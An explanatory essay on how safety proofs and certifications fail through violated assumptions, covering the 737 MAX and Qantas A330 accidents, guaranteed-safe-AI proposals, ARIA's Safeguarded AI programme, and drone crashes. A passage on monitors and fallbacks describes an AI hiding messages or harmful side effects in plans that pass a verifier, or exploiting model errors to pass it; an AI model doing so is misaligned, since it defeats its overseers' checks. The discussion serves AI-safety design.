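In November 2018 the FAA ordered operators to add instructions on erroneous sensor readings and the cutout switches to the flight manual. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. According to the NTSB, which draws on the preliminary Ethiopian report, the left sensor read 59° higher than the right. After the second activation the pilots discussed the cutout switches and then apparently used them. But the stabiliser was still out of position, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level.

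The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before the crash, so the motor was probably connected again. Five seconds later MCAS activated again and the nose went down. The crew lost the aircraft even though they had found the right switches, which the assessment had counted as a remedy.

### Was one sensor reliable enough?

KNKT estimates one sensor failure per million hours on the 737 MAX. That rate is acceptable if the effect of a failure is classed as major, but ten times too high if it is classed as hazardous. The estimate is very rough because it is based on a single failure.

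On older 737s, Boeing counted 25 activations of the column shaker, mostly because of faulty angle-of-attack readings, in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one per 10 million hours. At that rate, relying on one sensor was acceptable by a factor of 100 if the effect of a failure was major, borderline if it was hazardous, and unacceptable by a factor of 100 if it was catastrophic. Boeing's confidence in the sensor was reasonable, but it rated the effect of a sensor failure much too low.

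### What the investigators and Boeing concluded

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not properly accounted for how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the assumptions used for certification and what the crews experienced. The NTSB stressed that it was not judging the pilots' actions.

Boeing answered that it makes the same assumptions for all its models and that they follow FAA guidance. The investigators agree, which makes the problem larger, because other manufacturers could rely on the same guidance. The weakness was known by 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and industry reported that nobody had a method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design.

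NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, which amount to four demands:

1. Require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX, taking account of every alert that could accompany a failure, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary.
2. Require the same for all other airliners certified in the US, and inform foreign regulators.
3. Develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots, then write them into the certification rules.
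4. Set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action comes first when there are many alerts, and make such systems compulsory.

US law and FAA guidance on these assumptions have since changed.

KNKT criticises both Boeing and the regulator more strongly. Boeing briefed the FAA's flight-test staff on the 2.5° limit but did not update the safety assessment for the stabiliser, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the limit. KNKT found the FAA's oversight insufficient. The last four of its nine contributing factors concern the sensor's repair and installation, the incomplete defect report and the crew's handling of the emergency. Correct assumptions about pilots would not have prevented those mistakes, though they might well have led to a design that tolerated them.

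Boeing redesigned MCAS in three ways. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5° or more, which would have kept it off on both accident flights. It activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. It can never move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter by pulling on the column. Boeing also fixed the 737 MAX's warning that the sensors disagree and expanded pilot training.

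### How the A330 filtered its sensors

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 ft from Singapore to Perth when one of the Airbus A330's three air data units began sending false values. These units supply the flight control computers with airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and other measurements. The false values came as spikes, each lasting less than a second, and the unit marked them as valid.

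With three units, the obvious defence is to use the middle value, and the A330's computers did so for most measurements. They could not do so for the angle of attack, because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways, sensors 2 and 3 can agree with each other and both be wrong. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with a filter that ATSB describes in detail:

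1. Compare all three values 25 times a second.
2. If one differs too much from the middle value for more than 1 second, ignore that unit for the rest of the flight.
3. As soon as sensor 1 or 2 differs too much from the middle value, stop using the current readings and hold the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
4. When the 1.2 seconds are up, accept the current average of sensors 1 and 2 without further checks, then return to normal.

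In normal operation the computers also limit how fast the average can change, but they don't apply that limit to the value accepted in step 4.

The filter handles most faults well. If a sensor jumps to a wrong value and stays there, the computers reject that sensor's unit after 1 second, before the holding period ends. A single short spike has ended by the time the computers check the sensor again. But if a first spike lasts less than a second and a second is present exactly when the holding period ends, the computers accept the second spike as a valid reading.

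Airbus reproduced the accident in simulation with the following values.

| Moment | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | about 2.3° | about 2.3° | 2.3° |
| During the first spike | false | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 s after the first spike began | 50.6° (second spike) | 2.3° | about 26° |

At an angle of attack of 26°, the wing would be close to a stall or already in one, so two protective functions moved the elevators to push the nose down, one by 4° and the other by 6°. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

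The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon and the aircraft lost 650 ft. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. The ATSB reports that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened. A second, milder drop followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia.

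### Why the backups did not help

The A330 has three primary flight control computers and two secondary ones. Each contains two channels that check each other, and separate teams wrote the software for the two channels. But both teams worked from the same specification, which contained the gap.

The channels disagreed briefly during the first drop because they read the sensors at slightly different moments. The first computer then handed control of the elevators to the second, which used the same filter and was in charge when the next drop occurred.

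Airbus wrote the requirements in a formal graphical language and generated much of the software from them automatically. Automatic generation reduces mistakes in translating a specification into code, but not mistakes in the specification. Peer reviews, simulations and flight tests also missed the pattern. Airbus had already redesigned the algorithm once after finding a fault in the first version, according to *A333, en-route, West of Learmonth Australia, 2008*, a summary of the case.

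Attempting a formal proof might have revealed the gap, depending on the assumptions. The holding period covers only 30 samples, so a tool that explores every possible sequence of readings could probably have found the double spike quickly if its users had assumed the faulty unit could output any value. If they had assumed only steady errors, gradual drifts and single spikes, the proof would have succeeded and the gap would have remained.

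### How rare the pattern was

The accident was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. The fault in the air data unit had occurred three times in 128 million hours of operation, twice in the same unit. The ATSB could not establish what triggered the fault.

The bureau rates the accident as hazardous and finds its frequency within the permitted range. One case in 28 million hours is below the limit of 1 in 10 million hours. But with only one case, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in a billion to 1 in 5 million hours, so the evidence that the A330 met the limit is not strong.

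The hazardous rating is better supported. One of the two protective functions works only at high speed. Below 500 ft, the other waits 2 seconds before acting, and the computers would have rejected the faulty unit by then. When Airbus simulated a false command just above 500 ft, the aircraft lost less than 100 ft of altitude.

The A330 may therefore have met its safety requirement even though 119 people were injured, because the requirement was only that such an accident be very rare. The 737 MAX, by contrast, had two catastrophic accidents in less than five months from a condition that Boeing had rated as major.

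Airbus first gave crews a procedure for stopping the effects of a faulty air data unit, then redesigned the filter. Northrop Grumman, which made the unit, improved its ability to detect its own faults. ATSB (2011) states that incorrect data from any single unit cannot affect the filter's new algorithm.

### A listed assumption and a missing one

Boeing had written down its assumptions about how pilots would respond. An auditor who asked for the evidence would have found a simulator test that left out the shaking control column, the conflicting instrument readings and the repeated MCAS activations. A more realistic test would have been cheap compared with redesigning an aircraft in service.

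An audit of the A330's documents would probably have missed the double spike, because nobody had thought of it and the list of known faults contained no false entries. Engineers can protect themselves against such omissions by assuming less. For example, the assumption that one unit may send any values at all covers patterns that nobody has imagined.

Boeing's repair follows the same principle. Its engineers limited what MCAS can do, rather than keeping the old version and training pilots to respond faster, so the aircraft's safety depends much less on pilots diagnosing a problem quickly.

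Both aircraft still rely on the assumption that separate sensors will not fail together, as Mobileye does with its cameras and radar. If two of the A330's units gave similar wrong values at once, the computers would reject the correct one. Airbus had considered this case during development and judged it extremely improbable. On the 737 MAX, two sensors that both read too high by similar amounts could still activate MCAS, but only once, and the pilots could counter it.

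## Proposals to license advanced AI by proof

Aviation regulators limit how often each kind of failure may happen, and the manufacturer must argue that its design stays within those limits. Some researchers want a similar rule for powerful AI systems, with a proof or a calculated bound in place of engineers' judgement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should have to provide such a guarantee above some level of risk, because testers can miss a dangerous behaviour however long they look.

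Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't

In the robot and wall example, the world model would consist of the plant model, the disturbance bound and the sensor model. The AI can be a black box, because the verifier can check each plan the AI proposes before anyone acts on it.

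### What each grade would license

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The grades for world models run from 0 to 5.

| Grade | World model | What a proof would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The AI's outputs, but not their effects |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The simulator, whose assumptions nobody can list |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against known science | The world, as far as those tests go |
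| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The world, if the experts missed nothing |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Any system whose starting state is within the stated bounds |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | Properties that hold whatever the surroundings do |

The verifier's grades run from 0 to 10. Grades 1 to 5 are forms of testing. At grades 6 and 7, the search would cover every input if it ran forever, but it gives no firm bound when it stops. Strong guarantees need at least grade 8, where the verifier can measure how much it has not yet covered. Grade 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and grade 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read.

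A high grade for one part cannot make up for a low grade for another. For example, a grade 10 proof based on a grade 1 world model proves something only about a simulator.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest how to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

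(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the guarantee for a plan of 1,000 steps is only 37%. Suppose the AI takes one step per second and has to meet the aviation limit for catastrophic failures, one per billion hours. The formula then requires an error rate of about 1 in 3.6 trillion steps. This requirement is pessimistic, since many errors are harmless, but no amount of ordinary testing could confirm a rate that low.

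### Proof as the only path

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence. Under their proposal, programs would carry proofs that they meet their specifications, and computer chips would not run any program without one. DNA synthesisers and drones would not operate without a proof of safety.

The central argument for these proposals is that an AI cannot do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it is. People don't have to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a simple program can check the proof.

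The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that passed two proof checkers in July 2026 shows that checkers can fail, but developers can repair them. A more lasting difficulty is that "provably impossible" means impossible in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware with its own proofs, which moves the assumptions down to the physics of the chip. That would be real progress, but somebody would still have to check that the physical chip matches the proof's description of it.

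### An audit of the world model

Suppose an AI proposes how to run a power grid for the next hour. A modest specification is that supply never falls below demand. Forecasters expect demand of at most 33 GW, and the largest power station supplies 1.2 GW. If at most one station fails, a plan with 34.2 GW available meets it, because 34.2 − 1.2 = 33. If a storm disables two stations of that size, the grid is 1.2 GW short if demand reaches 33 GW.

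An engineer can audit this proof by asking for evidence about peak demand and simultaneous failures. The claim that a plan will cause no serious harm is much broader. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification.

| What the model must state | Robot and wall | "No serious harm" from the grid plan |
|---|---|---|
| How things respond | The brakes slow the robot by at least 4 m/s² | How generators, power lines and safety switches react |
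| Starting state | Distance and speed | Which lines are already damaged, and who depends on medical equipment at home |
| Disturbances | The brakes respond up to 0.1 s late | Storms and equipment failures, including several at once |
| Sensors | Readings are wrong by at most 0.1 m | How wrong the meters can be, including meters that somebody has hacked |
| People | Nobody moves the wall | What operators, customers and attackers might do |
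| Where the analysis ends | The robot has stopped | How many years to look ahead, and which losses count as serious |

Measurements can at least partly support the first four rows. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. Mitsch and colleagues did this for obstacles by letting them move at any speed up to V. The set is hard to choose. If it includes anything customers could do, they might all switch on every appliance at once, and no affordable plan passes, but if it includes only normal behaviour, the proof doesn't cover a panic.

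The last row partly involves a decision about values. Dalrymple and colleagues want the public to deliberate over which risks are acceptable, but a vote cannot establish whether a plan stays within the limits the public sets.

### Can anyone build such a model?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that proofs will give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. His example of what verification can do is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that bugs would not make the software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

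Dickson also argues that living things are too complex to model. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, but a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation would also need accurate data on the starting state of whatever it models. Google's map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same level of detail would need 1.4 million petabytes.

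Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, replies that a safety proof does not need this precision. Her *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends a sound overapproximation, a model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. She suggests showing that a virus cannot infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus passes. This cautious test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

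This answers the demand for complete starting data well, because a bound can replace an exact value, as it does for the wall robot's brakes. It is less convincing about complexity, because somebody still has to prove that the protein model never misses a way in, and Ammann concedes that the full scheme is too hard at present. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds describes the biology such proposals need as wildly beyond the state of the art. The claim is also narrower than "no harm", since a DNA sequence could encode a toxin instead of a virus.

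An even narrower claim is that a synthesiser never makes any sequence on a list of known pathogens. Engineers could probably prove most of that with today's software methods, but the proof would not cover a new pathogen designed by an AI.

Attackers make every gap in the model more dangerous because, unlike storms, they deliberately look for the combination of failures that the engineers left out. An AI that searches through thousands of plans for one that passes the verifier may also find one that passes only because the model is wrong. An error rate ε measured in ordinary operation would then be far too low.

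Omohundro, commenting on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, stresses that engineers can design systems to be provably safe. He wants to start with infrastructure, for example by proving that an attacker cannot extract a cryptographic key. A sceptic in the same discussion accepts that software can be proved secure against attack, but asks how anyone could prove a program harmless to others. A series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere, and the proof cannot include the code of every server on the internet.

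Dalrymple and colleagues have two broader replies. The first is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is right, and it is the best reason to build one even if the final proof never comes. The second is that an AI can carry out a complicated dangerous plan only if the world is predictable enough to model. But a safety proof has to cover every route to harm, not just the one an attacker needs to predict.

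### Narrow uses, monitors and fallbacks

Ammann limits the proposal to areas that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, and excludes chatbots. The guarantee need not be absolute. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the British programme described below, points out that a specification can allow a small probability of harm.

Ammann would also add a runtime monitor and a simple backup controller. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still keep the system safe if it took over a short time from now. Suppose the wall robot has exact sensors and instant brakes, and its backup is to brake. At 2 m/s, the robot needs 0.5 m to stop and covers 0.2 m in each 0.1 s step. An unverified AI can keep driving as long as the robot will have at least 0.5 m left after two more steps, so the backup takes over when the robot is 0.9 m from the wall.

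Every guarantee of this kind is conditional, and a monitor can check some of the conditions. Monitoring is therefore useful even with a real guarantee, although a reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objected that it would be pointless. The better objection is that some harms can't be undone once a monitor detects them. While a grid operator can return to the previous schedule, nobody can recall a virus after its release.

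An AI might also hide a message or a harmful side effect in a plan that passes. Ammann would require a proof that the plan is the only acceptable one, so that the AI can only submit it or decline. Few practical tasks have a single solution, so for the others she would limit how much information the AI can convey through its choice of plan. If 1,000 schedules are acceptable, choosing one can convey about 10 bits. That is too little to encode a computer virus, but the AI could still pick the worst of the 1,000.

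### A robot with a small verified part

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) tried a narrow guarantee on a robot that contains a large AI model. The large model interprets images and instructions, then passes a short list of numbers between −1 and 1 to a network with two layers of 32 neurons. This small network, which also reads the safety sensors, chooses the robot's action.

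The safety rules forbid certain actions for certain sensor readings, such as driving forward when an obstacle is close. The small network must obey them whatever numbers it receives, so a hallucination in the large model should not matter. Corsi and colleagues therefore verify only the small network.

The certified region is the set of inputs for which the tool certifies that the small network obeys the rules. The robot carries out the network's choice directly in that region, while elsewhere a safety filter first checks the choice and replaces it if necessary. In the simulated tasks, the region covered 78.9% to 99.4% of possible inputs. Because the tool relies on sampling, the network may still break a rule on some certified inputs. The target was to limit these to at most 0.5% of the region, with 99.99% confidence.

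Three propositions connect the size of the region to the robot's behaviour. Let c and u be the certified and uncertified shares of the input space, and ρ the permitted 0.5%. The number d measures how unevenly the robot visits the inputs, and is 1 if it visits them evenly. An episode has T steps and a maximum score of R.

| What the proposition limits | Upper bound | Indoor task, if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
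| Share of steps that break a rule | ρ·d·c | 0.39% |
| Share of steps that may need the filter | d·u | 21.1% |
| Score lost because of the filter | T·d·u·R | Over 100 × R |

The limit on the lost score is too loose to be useful, because it allows the robot to lose over 100 times the maximum score it can earn. The other two limits depend on d, which is probably enormous. The indoor robot takes 11 laser readings, but in a fixed room its position and heading determine all of them. The readings it can encounter therefore fill almost none of the 11-dimensional input space, and d would be infinite if the sensors were exact.

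The tests are more informative. In simulation, the robots broke no rules with the filter, but when they used an off-the-shelf AI model, success in the indoor task fell from 80.1% to 68.2%. A physical robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the filter and collided in 27.8% of runs without it. This is encouraging, but 18 runs are too few to rule out a true collision rate as high as 19% with the filter.

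The certificate covers one step at a time, so it is an open-loop property, like those proved for ACAS Xu. It leaves out an argument about the robot's motion across steps. That argument might be short for a slow robot among stationary obstacles, since the simulated indoor robot moves at most 6.3 cm per step.

That argument would also need a sensor model. Corsi and colleagues assume that the safety sensors are properly calibrated, but even a calibrated laser scanner can lose rays to a reflective surface, as happened with the model racing car. If the 11 rays are evenly spaced over 180°, they are 31 cm apart at a distance of 1 m, so a chair leg can stand between two of them. The certificate does not cover rules that depend on recognising objects, such as keeping a glass away from the edge of a table.

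### Safeguarded AI in late 2026

The largest attempt to put the idea into practice is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple designed the programme, and Ammann now directs it. The original plan was to show that powerful AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that such AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

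In April 2025, ARIA funded nine teams to develop guarantees for safety-critical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). In late 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI because Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills, as he explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). ARIA later dropped a planned second round of physical applications and moved its main focus to cybersecurity.

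In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient. It is building open-source tools that help AI agents write models and proofs and help people audit them. The programme is due to end in 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new cybersecurity projects that share £22 million and address problems such as containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices.

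ARIA describes its work on medicine supply chains in more detail than any other physical application. The team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and is working with companies to test its tools. ARIA gives no figures for how well the models match real supply chains or how much risk a proof has ruled out, so the project is not yet evidence that the approach works outside software.

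The move to cybersecurity has a better record behind it. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier US military programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

### What cheaper proofs change

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but did not expect it to help soon with models of the world. The forecast about proofs has held up well. Besides Claude's proofs about open-source libraries, Google DeepMind's agents have proved that the core encryption code of the messaging app Signal meets its specified security properties, as reported in Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026).

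If proofs were easier to produce, the assumptions could improve too, because engineers could allow for a wider range of disturbances or prove a separate theorem for each type of road surface, as Koopman and colleagues proposed for cars. AI can also draft world models and look for cases that a specification omits. Ammann expects this to speed up modelling considerably.

The evidence that a model matches the world comes from measurements, which don't get easier to make when proofs get easier to produce. Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proofs become more common, and wants people to audit those most carefully. Software engineers can run millions of automated tests of an assumption overnight, but biologists testing a model of how viruses enter human cells have to do laboratory experiments, and some of the most important ones would be too dangerous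 to perform.

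## How often failures trace to violated assumptions

Tests and accidents have contradicted several assumptions behind safety proofs and certificates, and audits have cast doubt on others. Of the eight cases below, two are airliners that had safety assessments, and the other six had proofs.

| Case | Proved or certified property | Assumption that failed or is doubtful | Stated? | Could a monitor check it? | What followed |
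|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor drone near a fan | The drone stays in its safe set | Unmodelled acceleration is at most 2 m/s² | Yes | Yes, by comparing predicted and measured acceleration | Repeated floor strikes without a monitor, none with it |
| Model racing car | The car stays 0.3 m from the walls | Every laser ray returns the true distance | Yes | Partly, but the proof supplies no fallback | Verified controllers were safe in 64 of 100 runs among reflective surfaces |
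| ACAS Xu prototype | Single outputs of the networks are right | Right single outputs keep aircraft apart | No | No, it needs analysis before flight | Near collisions in simulation |
| Following distance for cars | A car that responds properly does not hit the car ahead | The car can always brake at the assumed rate | Yes | Partly, since ice can appear without warning | Calculated gaps are too short on ice and on bends |
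| Image classifier | The label is stable within a radius | Real changes stay within the radius | Yes | No, the system never sees the unaltered image | Fog and stickers fall outside the certificate |
| Three distributed systems | The servers follow their protocols | Unverified code, tools and network behave as modelled | Partly | Partly, though tests before use find most faults | 16 bugs |
| Boeing 737 MAX | A false MCAS activation is at most "major" | Pilots counter it within seconds | Yes | Not in time, but a simulator could test it | Two crashes, 346 deaths |
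| Airbus A330 | The filter keeps false readings from the controls | Two short spikes never come 1.2 s apart | No | Yes, because the sensors disagreed | 119 people injured |

In five of the eight cases, someone had stated the assumption before it failed or came into doubt. These cases attracted attention when something went wrong or looked likely to, so the proportion is not an estimate of how often engineers state their assumptions.

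### Why the share is 100%

Violated assumptions account for 100% of the failures of systems with valid safety proofs, however good or bad those systems are, because a valid proof rules out harm when all its assumptions hold. This includes failures caused by errors in the proof checker, if the proof's assumptions include that the checker works.

That share follows from the definition, so an engineer can't act on it. It is more useful to know which assumption failed, whether anyone had written it down, and how often assumptions fail without causing harm.

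Identifying the false assumption can take some work. *Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design* (2026) describes a very small drone that follows a wall and should stay 200 mm away from it. If the drone comes closer, it may have detected the wall too late, or overestimated the distance because of an error in its position. It may also have detected an obstacle without starting the avoidance manoeuvre. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and developers need a recording of the flight to choose between them. Here, they use the recording to decide to add an explicit position error to the model.

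Harmless violations are even harder to count because nobody writes accident reports about them. Suppose an assumption is violated 1,000 times and two of those violations cause collisions. The accident files would attribute both collisions to the violated assumption but would not include the 998 violations that did no damage. Ruchkin and colleagues counted harmless violations in simulation, but only for a toy car and an underwater vehicle.

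### Failure counts from ordinary systems

The main studies of failures in software and control systems use some categories that resemble violated proof assumptions. However, they do not sort failures by those assumptions, and few of the systems are likely to have had a proof.

Many failures start with a specification that leaves something out. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 incidents involving control systems and assigned each a primary cause. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the cause was an inadequate specification in 44% of cases and a change after commissioning in 20%. Design and implementation accounted for 15%, operation and maintenance for 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%.

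The figures are old because HSE's *Out of control* (2003) kept the incident analysis from its 1995 edition. The booklet uses its cases to teach readers about preventable defects, so they are probably not a random sample. Even a random sample of 34 with a share of 44% would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 29% to 61%.

Inadequate specifications overlap with violated assumptions, though the two are not quite the same. An engineer who leaves a situation out of the specification has in effect assumed that it won't arise. The 20% for later changes is at least as relevant to proofs, because an assumption that was true when engineers checked it can become false after somebody replaces a part or installs an update.

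Robyn Lutz found a similar pattern in spacecraft software in 1993. She traced 87 safety-related errors from Voyager and 122 from Galileo back to the human errors behind them, and then to flaws in how the teams worked. According to acolyer's (2017) summary of her results, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, about half of the faults were functions that existed but behaved wrongly. Among the safety-related errors that arose because developers failed to recognise a requirement correctly, nearly half involved a requirement that nobody had identified. Developers often made false assumptions about their software's environment, partly because nobody had documented how the hardware behaved. Testers caught these errors before the software went into use, so the study is evidence of what engineers get wrong, not of how often spacecraft fail.

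The broadest count of failures outside testing comes from NASA. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* analyses 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, 49 of them in spacecraft, launch vehicles, aircraft and missiles. Two teams searched for well-documented cases and judged each in hindsight. In 22 incidents (40%), extra code could have prevented the outcome, often by handling a situation nobody had anticipated. Eight incidents (15%) began with unexpected sensor input, and the teams judged that code was missing in seven of them. Only ten (18%) were traditional programming mistakes, the kind that proofs about code are best at preventing.

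Prokop acknowledges that some of the coding is subjective, and the airliner accidents show how much this matters. The dataset traces both the 737 MAX crashes and the Qantas accident to sensor input, whereas the US accident investigators focused on Boeing's assumptions about pilots. It also marks the 737 MAX as an "unknown-unknown", meaning that nobody could have found the problem beforehand with reasonable effort. That seems wrong, because a more realistic simulator test could have exposed it.

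Bug reports for drones suggest that bugs in the handling of sensor faults are especially likely to cause crashes. *Avis* (Taylor, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 394 reports from 2016 to 2019 for two open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4. After excluding duplicates, vague reports and problems with development tools, it classified the remaining 215 bugs by root cause. Sensor-fault bugs made up 20% of the total but 40% of those that caused crashes, so they were about 2.7 times as likely as other bugs to cause a crash.

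In one example, the drone's motion sensors fail when it is less than 2 m above the ground while landing. ArduPilot responds by flying home using GPS. This is safe at normal heights, but GPS measures altitude too coarsely to guide a climb from so close to the ground, so the drone can crash when it could have finished landing. Taylor and colleagues noticed that developers often chose a default action, such as returning home, and assumed the drone could carry it out.

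Larger studies classify the faulty code, so they reveal less about assumptions. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* reports that one team examined 569 bugs in the same two autopilots and found 168 specific to drones. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) lists the categories, which include wrong limits on parameters, misused formulas and mismatches between hardware and software. A wrong limit might come from a typing error or a false belief about the motors, and the category does not distinguish between them.

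The same problem affects software for self-driving cars. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,331 bug fixes in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. Two people classified each fix independently, then resolved any disagreements. Path planning accounted for 22.9% of the fixes, adapting to the environment for 4.2% and interpreting sensor data for 2.3%.

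The two smaller figures are not a reliable count of false assumptions about the world. Chen and colleagues' example of an environmental repair is an ordinary slip, a line of code that cleared the wrong data when a message arrived late. They also included only repairs confined to a single file. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites a study of 221 bugs in seven robot systems, where failures often involved several components even when the repair touched one file. The location of a repair is therefore a poor guide to which component relied on a false assumption.

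### Amazon's delivery drones

Accident investigations give more detail about individual failures. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone, which takes off, flies and lands autonomously, has had several well-documented crashes. Accounts of the crashes mention no formal proof of its software, so each assumption below is inferred from what happened.

On 16 December 2024, two MK30 drones at Amazon's test range in Oregon cut power to their propellers within minutes of each other, at 217 ft and 183 ft, and fell to the ground. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that false lidar readings caused the software to register the drones as landed. The NTSB's probable cause for one of the crashes, as copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. The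 software relied on the assumption that a drone is on the ground whenever its sensors indicate that it is.

Accounts differ on what triggered the fault. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* states that the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. Both report that the altitude readings were wrong. A monitor that checked only for rain might therefore have missed the fault, while one that compared the altitude with a second source could have caught it in any weather.

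The previous model had such a source in two switches that closed on contact with the ground. According to a person familiar with the design, that model registered a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed. At 200 ft, both switches would normally have been open, so a false lidar reading alone would not have stopped the propellers. Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting misleading and objected to the claim that the old sensors would have prevented the crashes. For this fault, the claim seems to follow from the voting rule, though switches can also stick. Amazon later said the newer model now uses several sensor inputs to prevent such accidents.

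Another assumption about altitude held in Oregon but not in Arizona, where desert dust could interfere with the sensors. Amazon paused its commercial flights in January 2025 to deal with this and resumed them in April. No account links the dust to a crash, so the violation appears to have been found before it caused one.

In February 2025, an Amazon test failed in a different way. Engineers had placed a cart in the delivery area, and an employee deliberately flew another drone above the MK30. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the MK30 detected the other drone, descended to avoid it and struck the cart. The MK30 came to rest on the ground, then made an unplanned ascent, began to oscillate and crashed. Descending to avoid traffic overhead is safe only if the space below is clear. The NTSB filed the crash under its standard categories "Aircraft control - Pilot"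 and "Ground equipment", so a researcher searching the database for false assumptions would probably miss it.

The clearest case is a pair of collisions in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), an unofficial copy of the investigation record, gives the times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 06:58 | Ground crews scan the area from rooftops and find no obstruction |
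| 07:30–08:00 | Workers erect a mobile crane, later extended to about 197 ft |
| 09:49 | The first drone strikes the crane |
| 09:56 | The second drone departs on its delivery |
| 09:58 | The second drone strikes the crane |

The drones' planned altitude was about 200 ft. Crews scanned twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so the procedure depended on the assumption that no tall obstacle would appear between scans. That assumption was easy to state and fairly easy to monitor. The second drone left about seven minutes after the first hit the crane, so a rule grounding the fleet after an unexplained loss of contact might have prevented the second collision. The record does not include a probable cause.

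### A bound on the risk

These failures show why a proof cannot establish a low accident rate by itself. Let H be the event that harm occurs during an hour of operation, and V the event that at least one assumption fails during that hour. Then

P(H) = P(H and V) + P(H and not V) ≤ P(V) + P(H | not V)

The first term on the right is P(V), the probability of a violation, because harm together with a violation cannot be more likely than the violation alone. The second term is the chance of harm when every assumption holds. A valid proof makes the second term zero, or keeps it within a stated limit if the guarantee is probabilistic, but it does not change P(V).

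If there are several assumptions, P(V) is at most the sum of their chances of failing, whether or not the failures are independent. For example, if four assumptions each fail in one hour out of 10,000, P(V) is at most 4 in 10,000.

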